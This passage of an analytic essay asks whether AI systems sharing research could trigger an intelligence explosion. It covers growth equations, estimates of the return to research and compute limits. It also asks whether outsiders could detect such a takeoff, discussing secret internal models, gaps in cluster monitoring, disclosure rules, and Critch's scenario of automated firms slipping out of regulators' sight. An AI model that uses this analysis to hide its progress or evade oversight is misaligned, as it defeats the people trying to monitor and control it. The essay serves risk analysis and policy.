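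A second original illustration gives a smaller gain. Suppose research output rises as the square root of effort, so four times as many researchers make twice as much progress. A hundred AIs working separately each progress at speed 1 and mostly make the same discoveries. If they share everything and divide up the work, they act as one team with an effort of 100 and progress at speed √100, or 10.

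Sharing makes the AIs ten times as fast but does not by itself change the shape of their growth. If a single AI would have leveled off after twenty years, the group would level off at the same height after two. Ord points out that even a tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year, with many of the dangers of an explosion.

An equation from the economist Charles Jones, which several recent papers apply to AI, helps to explain when sharing would do more:

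dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much it achieves with a given amount of compute. L is the research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers avoid duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the rate of progress. The square root in the illustration corresponds to λ = 1/2. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new discoveries become as the easy ones run out.

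If L is fixed and β is above zero, percentage growth slows as A rises. Raising L from 1 to 100 makes growth faster at any given level of A, but it still slows as A rises. If AIs do the research, L can rise too, because when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then L = C × A, where C is the available compute, and the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, percentage growth speeds up as A rises.

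Researchers usually express how gains compound as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the return to research. r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When r is above 1, each doubling of effort produces more than enough extra AI labor for the next doubling.

Exchange could therefore determine whether progress speeds up or slows down, by reducing duplication. Suppose β is 0.6. If secretive projects keep repeating each other's work and λ is 0.5, r is 0.83 and progress slows down. If sharing raises λ to 0.7, r becomes 1.17 and progress speeds up. The eleven AIs in the earlier illustration took off because their partners' follow-up improvements were all new. If several partners kept finding the same improvement, the group's total would be less than 1.1.

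Crossing the threshold makes less difference at first than it may seem to. The next table uses Jones's equation with β = 0.5 and assumes the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| Return to research (r) | Years for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.9 |
| 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.2 | 7.5 |
| 2.0 | 3.3 |

The starting speed can matter more than whether the return, r, is above or below 1. If a huge AI workforce completed the first doubling in a month, the software would be a thousand times as efficient within 14 months, even with r at 0.8.

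### Estimates of the return to research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared how fast software had been improving with how fast the number of researchers had been growing. If efficiency doubles faster than research effort, the return is above 1. They looked at several areas of computing, including image recognition, where the compute needed to run a system at a given level of performance halved about every 15 months between 2012 and 2017. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would allow a software intelligence explosion once AIs could do all the work.

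Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, listed their estimate with several others:

| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Several areas of software (Eth and Davidson) | None given | 1–4 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
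| AI efficiency, mainly the cost of running models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates of the return are above 1, but most of their ranges extend below it. Tadepalli's own estimate is just above 1, because the efficiency of AI models rose about 2.5-fold a year while the research staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. But the companies' compute was also growing quickly, and some of the improvement may have depended on it. If so, the return with compute held fixed would be lower.

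Tadepalli also argues that a single number hides the difference between the quantity and quality of researchers. In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

Tadepalli's model therefore requires AI to quickly become both more efficient at the research tasks it can do and capable of more of them. If only efficiency improves, the AIs finish their part ever faster but have to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks without supplying any more AI labor.

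Tadepalli estimated the second requirement from tests by METR, an evaluation nonprofit. The tests measure the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people. This gives a return of 3.45 for capability, which is above the threshold of 1, but the range of 0.60 to 8.22 includes values below it.

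In simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of cases. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, since the simulations cover a range of published estimates and the model leaves out some important limits. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of cases. If efficiency is the bottleneck, AIs would speed up a takeoff most by trading ways to get more research from the same chips.

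#### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score, raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. The calculation assumes a return to research of about 1. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

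The recent figure appears to be lower. Anthropic's engineers estimated in early 2026 that AI had made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, over roughly the same period, so productivity rose by a compounded average of about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is too high, which would make the average lower still. But they also expect the gain per point to be rising, so the current gain may be higher than the average.

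The 15 percent threshold is uncertain. If the return to research were 1.89, as in the language model estimate above, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent, and 9 percent would be enough to cross it. Studies also count research effort differently. Tadepalli counts staff, while Cunningham and colleagues include the compute that researchers use. Their calculation is better evidence that the loop was fairly close to the threshold than that it was safely below it.

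#### Feedback through the whole economy

Feedback from the wider economy could make up for weak returns in software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one sector helps research in others. AI also increases output, some of which pays for more research. By "explosive" they mean growth faster than exponential. Like Burtsev's network of developers, the economy can pass the threshold even if no single sector does.

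In one simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, also considers the case where AI takes over the same share of work in every sector. An 8 percent share is enough to double the long-run growth rate, and 13 percent is enough to make growth explosive. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in ordinary production, because returns to chip research have been unusually high.

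These low thresholds assume that the tasks AI can't do never become a bottleneck. The paper describes such bottlenecks as important in reality, though AI could overcome them by taking over new tasks fast enough. It also says that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to explode. The model supports a collective takeoff of the kind Hanson expected, in which the economy doubles in weeks or months, but the model's feedback loop includes factories and chips as well as software.

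### Compute, experiments and training time

AI labs use much of their compute to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training of its models and the rest to experiments and other development work. If each new idea needs a large experiment, a million AI researchers may get little more done than a thousand with the same chips. Attempts to measure how well extra researchers can replace extra experiments have been inconclusive.

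Sharing results would help with this limit. If ten companies each test the same bad idea, they use ten times the compute needed to rule it out. A group that publishes its failed tests can use the other nine-tenths of that compute to test new ideas. This saving may be one of the strongest reasons to expect a group that shares to improve faster than separate projects with the same total compute.

Sharing does much less if the best methods need very large training runs. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older models with and without particular innovations and projected the effects to larger models. They could account for a 6,930-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grew with compute contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of only about 2.6 for changes that helped equally at any size.

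Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which improving software efficiency helps only until it matches the available training compute. If compute is 100 in their units, raising efficiency from 1 to 100 makes the model a hundred times as capable, but raising it further does nothing until the developer gets more chips. Ten companies with a tenth of the chips each could share every method they found, but they would also have to pool their hardware to carry out the one large training run needed to benefit from those methods.

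Progress could continue for a while on a fixed amount of hardware. Eth and Davidson expect that the first AIs able to do all AI research could far outnumber today's leading human researchers. They also point out that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so each generation of AIs might be able to run more of them on the same chips. But a developer has to trade faster training against better models. If a new method halves the compute that training requires, the developer can train the same model in half the time or a better model in the same time.

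Training a new model can also take months. Eth and Davidson think developers could shorten training runs as methods improve, which would keep the process accelerating until the runs reached the minimum length that Ord describes. Groups of AIs can avoid some of the wait by exchanging tools and written skills, which work without retraining. Those improvements spread quickly but probably run out sooner than gains from training new models.

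Data could be another limit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists it alongside compute as something that could slow software progress. AIs might have to wait for information from people or physical experiments when no program can check the data they generate for themselves.

AI may also improve some parts of the process much faster than others. Suppose half the compute in a training run goes to a step that AI can improve and half to a step that it can't. Even if AI eliminates the compute needed for the first step, the whole run only becomes twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the unimproved step uses nearly all the compute. Another spurt could follow if AI then learned to improve that step too.

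### How much AI research AI can do

The estimates of explosive growth depend on AIs doing most of the research, and AIs already do a good deal of it. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers surveyed by METR thought AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Progress may not have risen as much, since engineers may use AI to write things they would not otherwise have bothered with.

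OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The increase suggests how useful its researchers find AI, but it doesn't measure how much of the work AI can do. Developers also publish test results with their new models. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem, where the goal is to improve a measurable result, but rarely succeed at complex debugging. These results are hard to put on a common scale.

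The tasks that AI can't do limit how much it speeds up research. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only twice as fast. To speed research up tenfold, AI would have to do 90 percent of the work.

Choosing what to investigate is one of the harder parts of research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with people's. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. A model that chooses better could get more out of a fixed supply of experiments, but adding copies of a weaker model could not achieve this.

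The evidence on whether AI can do original research is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, in which AI-generated ideas for AI research received high ratings compared with ideas from people. They also cite Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, who described four attempts in 2026 to have AI do research by itself and found weaknesses in how it judged what was worth pursuing and how it carried out the work.

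Cunningham and colleagues think agents might keep raising benchmark scores but remain less good at major breakthroughs, such as finding a way for models to learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings. In that case, a group of agents that shared all its findings could improve rapidly at software and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but much more slowly at other things. That would change if one agent found a way for models to learn from far less data, because the method could help in many other fields.

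## Could outsiders fail to see it?

Hoffman noted that self-improvement could be hard to detect in its early stages, because it might need few inputs from outside. Trade brings in outside inputs, and each exchange can leave a payment, a purchase record or a partner who knows what was traded. A group of AIs that improves by trading should therefore be easier to notice than an AI that improves alone, though how much easier depends on who is trading with whom.

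### What trade leaves behind

Fast self-improvement through trade on an open market would be hard to hide from outsiders, because outsiders are the customers. An AI that sells a better training method to anyone who pays has to advertise it. The buyers learn what the method does, and payment companies keep a record of the sale. Outsiders might still misjudge the combined effect of many sales. If a thousand sellers each offer a small improvement, perhaps nobody will know what the improvements do together until someone combines them.

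When AI systems exchange work inside one company, there are no invoices for outsiders to see. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a case from April 2026 in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed ideas, tested them and shared their findings with one another. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

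The agents' experiment used about $18,000 of compute. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Nobody outside the company could have found the experiment in a total that large, and the public knows of it because Anthropic chose to publish it. Exchange among AIs with a single owner is the easiest kind to hide, but it also least resembles trade.

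Companies could also share improvements within a closed group. Swapping methods requires no payment, so it might not appear in any company's accounts, but each company that joins adds people who know the secret. Suppose, as an illustration, that each person who knows has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in any month, independently of the others. Twenty people would have an 89 percent chance of keeping the secret for six months, and 200 people would have a 30 percent chance. Five companies with 200 such people each would have about a 0.25 percent chance. Any member could also profit by selling what it had learned to a company outside the group.

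### Steady progress, sudden releases

Outsiders judge a company's progress mostly by the models it releases. If ability doubles every d weeks and the company releases its best model every r weeks, each release is 2^(r/d) times as capable as the one before. Ability must be measured by a quantity that can double, such as the compute an older design would need to match the new model.

| Time for ability to double | Gain per release, 13 weeks apart | Gain per release, 4 weeks apart |
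|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 13 weeks | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 weeks | 9.5 times | 2 times |
| 2 weeks | About 90 times | 4 times |

Progress inside the company is smooth in every row. At a doubling time of two weeks, staff would see ability rise by about 5 percent a day, while customers would see it rise 90-fold with a single release. To limit each increase to 1.4-fold, the company would have to release a new model every week.

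The essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* predicts that if AI companies keep their usual release rhythm while progress speeds up, AI's usefulness will grow continuously inside the companies and discontinuously outside them. A commenter replied that a slow and predictable acceleration might not feel like a jump, and that a smarter AI is often not much more useful. This objection has some force for the top half of the table, but a 90-fold gain would be hard to miss unless it lay entirely in abilities that few customers use.

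Something like a small jump happened in 2026. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February and Claude Mythos Preview scored about 161 in April. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which read these scores off a graph, calculated that a gain of that size had previously taken roughly six months. Mythos Preview may simply have been a larger model, in which case progress could return to its earlier pace. Anthropic's own staff knew about the improvement weeks before the model was released. In March, the company polled 130 of its research employees on how much the model increased their output.

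Outsiders saw a larger gap at the end of the year because Anthropic chose to show it. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes charts showing three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. So far, outsiders have been behind by weeks or months. That delay matters little when ability takes half a year to double, but a great deal when it takes two weeks.

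### Why a company might hide it

In the table, outsiders are surprised even though nobody is trying to surprise them. A company might also keep its best models secret on purpose. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* says that companies have rarely had internal models much better than their public ones, and gives several reasons why this could change:

- An AI that can do research may be worth more to its owner working on the next model than serving customers.
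- Rivals might race harder if they learned that an intelligence explosion had begun.
- A foreign government might steal the model and quickly close the gap.
- The company's own government might shut the project down, nationalize it, or make it a military program with secrecy rules of its own.

AI workers would also make secrets easier to keep. The essay describes a hypothetical secret weapons project in North Korea whose researchers cannot leave the site, take frequent lie-detector tests and know that someone reads everything they write. Few companies could treat people this way, and the researchers would probably do worse work. But a company can already record everything an AI reads and writes, erase its memory and keep it on the company's own computers. A few senior scientists could direct thousands of AIs, and the company could move the staff replaced by the AIs to other teams to avoid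 a noticeable wave of departures. In the earlier illustration, cutting the number of people who know from 200 to 20 raises the chance of keeping the secret for six months from 30 to 89 percent.

One reviewer of the essay doubted that a company would reorganize itself so drastically, since companies change slowly and tend to respect what their employees want. The author thought this would be only a small problem if senior leaders were determined. It may be a bigger problem than that, because the plan needs the cooperation of the engineers it would sideline.

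Safety rules have also focused more on products than on what happens before a product exists. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) pointed out that many companies' policies centered on testing a model before its public release. That approach suits a product that mainly endangers its buyers, but a model that does AI research has its largest effects inside the company, possibly months before there is anything to release. Under such a policy, a company that never released the model would never reach the point of testing it.

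### What would give it away

Data centers are hard to hide. Satellites photograph them, and power companies know how much electricity they use. But most of the construction would come before the fast self-improvement, and a building full of chips looks the same whether the chips are answering customers or running AI researchers. An observer could compare a company's total capacity with what its customers seem to use, and ask what the rest is for. This would require knowing how much compute each public model takes to run, and the company could quietly lower that amount by distilling a smaller model and serving it instead.

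Outsiders have already misjudged a similar quantity, the compute used to train Anthropic's models. In December 2026, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people generally overestimated it. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10^26 operations would keep 30,000 chips busy for about 96 days and cost about $140 million. That is 1.4 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter, so outsiders could know the company's total spending quite well and still be badly wrong about any one model.

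If people overestimate a model's training compute by a factor of three, they will underestimate its software efficiency by the same factor. Outsiders could see that Claude models were improving, but they attributed too much of the improvement to larger training runs and too little to better methods. This is the closest case on record to software progress that outsiders failed to see.

It also weakens the plan to control AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user points out that many proposed international agreements rely on such monitoring. If a frontier model needs fewer chips than expected, smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon be enough for one. Another user replied that the statement covers "most" of the year's models, so the strongest ones may well have used more chips.

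#### Money

A secret project would need funding, and investors like to see users and revenue. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers costs from $70 million to $2 trillion plausible and takes $10 billion to $100 billion as its main case. Private investors have funded projects in that range before, and the essay lists the Channel Tunnel, at $21 billion in current money, and an Australian gas project at $54 billion. A company could also keep selling weaker models, or sell a few trading firms limited access to a strong one at a high price.

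Increased spending has since weakened this objection. At the rate Josh You reports, the essay's main case would cost what Anthropic spends in one to ten quarters. A company might be able to fund a secret project of that size by redirecting money its investors had already supplied, without finding new ones.

#### Staff and spies

Employees might warn the public, but a warning would work only if people believed it. Someone who announced online that the intelligence explosion had started would sound like the many people who have exaggerated AI's abilities for years. Commenters on the essay thought a whistleblower would need proof, such as internal papers, a large set of messages, or logs of a model doing research by itself. One suggested that a company could spread false leaks in advance so that nobody would take a real one seriously.

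Foreign intelligence services would probably find out anyway, and a government that expects this has less reason to insist on secrecy. But spies don't usually tell the public what they learn. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. Soviet agents passed on its designs while the American public knew nothing about it. Rival governments could similarly know about a secret intelligence explosion while voters and most officials in the company's own country did not.

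#### Learning from customers

A company may also need customers to improve its models. Drexler's translation service, for instance, learns from every copy in use. If AIs must deal with many people and situations to keep learning, a company that withdraws its best model from the public will fall behind one that does not, and a secret takeoff will tend to stall.

The strength of this objection depends on what the AI has to learn. A medical model probably needs doctors and patients. AI research is different because the company that builds the model can also use it for that work. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase. Each correction from an engineer shows where the model went wrong. An AI could therefore get a lot of practice at the skill that matters most for recursive self-improvement without being used outside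 the company. It would have less chance to learn about the rest of the world, so a hidden system might be far ahead at research but ordinary at other work.

### What companies disclose

Much of the secrecy around AI research is meant to keep information from competitors, and it keeps the public uninformed only as a side effect. Evidence that a company has made an improvement often helps rivals copy it. If a company reports that a particular change to its training method halved the compute it needed, regulators learn that progress is speeding up, but rivals also learn what to try next.

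Anthropic gave METR a high level of access to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of the redacted evidence could also be read in more than one way, and researchers at both organizations remained quite uncertain about it. Other outsiders therefore have to rely on the assessors' uncertain judgment.

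Outsiders cannot rely on public tests to detect fast self-improvement. Anthropic says that these tests reveal a good deal about what models can do but not how much the models speed up AI development. The tests also cannot show improvement beyond the highest level they can measure. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR could measure at the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) later reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

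#### Figures the companies have volunteered

Companies began to publish more about their internal progress during 2026. *When AI builds itself* includes a test in which each new Claude model speeds up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These figures depend on how much room the original program left for improvement, so they don't translate into real training speeds. Outsiders can still use them to compare one model with the next.

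Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AIs do themselves, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. It also described plans to place evaluators from several organizations inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. These evaluators would not have to wait for the next release.

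In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models, figures that companies normally keep private (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

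Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. Outsiders could use the resulting models and notice that they were better, but for about nine months they could not see that the loss was falling so much faster.

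The sudden bend in the line may be partly a measurement error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord suspected such an error and that OpenAI admitted the test text was small, but Mowshowitz doubted that this explained the bend. He also noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later stages of training, which pretraining loss does not measure. Anyone who tracked only pretraining loss would have concluded that OpenAI was making no progress during the period when its models learned to reason.

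Twelve days after Pachocki's post, Kaplan (2026) answered with Anthropic's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He listed the same limitation among the drawbacks of using loss to decide when companies should slow down. Both men want companies to track progress so that they can hold back until they can better understand and monitor their AIs. That requires a measure outsiders can check, but the companies still choose what to publish and when.

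#### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. These summaries are normally due every three months, the same interval as in the first column of gains in the table. If ability doubled every two weeks, a model could become about 90 times as capable between one summary and the next.

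The law counts a model as frontier only if its training took more than 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below that threshold. According to IT之家, McCandlish warned that a rule based on 10^26 alone could miss capable models, and said Anthropic had been recommending a threshold of 10^25 since June. He also wanted rules to depend partly on what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. A lower threshold would catch more models for now, but it would need lowering again each time the software became more efficient.

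A pause in development would be even harder to verify. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but warns that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". A company that cheated could gain the lead, so the others would want strong evidence before they stopped.

### An economy in plain view

Outsiders might also have all the evidence but be unable to follow it. The people closest to the work can be the first to lose track. Anthropic reports that its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it. It quotes an employee who says that on days when everything breaks, they realize "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

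Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, let the public watch a large group of agents. People could read it but were not supposed to post. An owner signed an agent up by having it read a skill file, and the agent then posted, commented and voted by itself. Some agents traded, in the broad sense, by exchanging practical tips, such as how to operate an owner's phone remotely. The site soon claimed about 1.5 million agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found that the site's database was unprotected and that outsiders could have posted as any agent. The data also showed that about 17,000 people owned all the agents.

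Moltbook shows how hard a public community of agents can be to interpret, though it is not an example of a takeoff, because nobody showed that its agents became more capable by talking to each other. Every post was public, yet readers could not tell how many independent agents there were, or which of the more alarming posts came from people. The volume of text is also a problem. If a million agents each write 100 words a day, a person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours would cover about one word in 800. Readers could take samples or have other AIs write summaries, but a sample may miss a rare and important exchange.

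The flash crash of 2010 is an earlier example from financial markets. It was mostly over in about half an hour, but regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, even though the exchanges had records of the trades.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a whole economy of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his story, companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions and then let it replace the managers. Firms that keep people in charge fall behind. The automated firms trade mostly with each other, in construction, materials and manufacturing, until they can supply all of one another's needs. One of them develops software that can upgrade the management software, so the group begins to improve itself. People are pleased at first because goods are cheap and plentiful.

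In Critch's story, the firms find human banks too slow and switch to their own digital currencies. Regulators then lose the records they would need to learn how the firms produce so much. Trade therefore leaves useful records only if people can read the system that keeps them. By the time people are sure that the firms are not serving them, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. This happens without a hidden laboratory or a takeover by a single AI.

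*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control even without a fast takeoff. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AIs take over those roles, people have less to bargain with, and any company or country that holds back falls behind its competitors. Each step may be public and even popular, so the danger is less that people fail to notice the change than that they can do little about it.

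People could see that an economy was growing fast even if they didn't understand how it worked. For example, they could notice that a group of AIs ordered twice as many chips this month as last without knowing how it designs them. In Critch's scenario, regulators know that output is soaring but can't explain it. So an open economy of AIs is unlikely to produce a jump that nobody sees, unless it grows too fast for the statistics to keep up. The US government publishes its first estimate of a quarter's output about a month after the quarter ends. In Hanson's fastest scenarios, the economy would have at least doubled by then.
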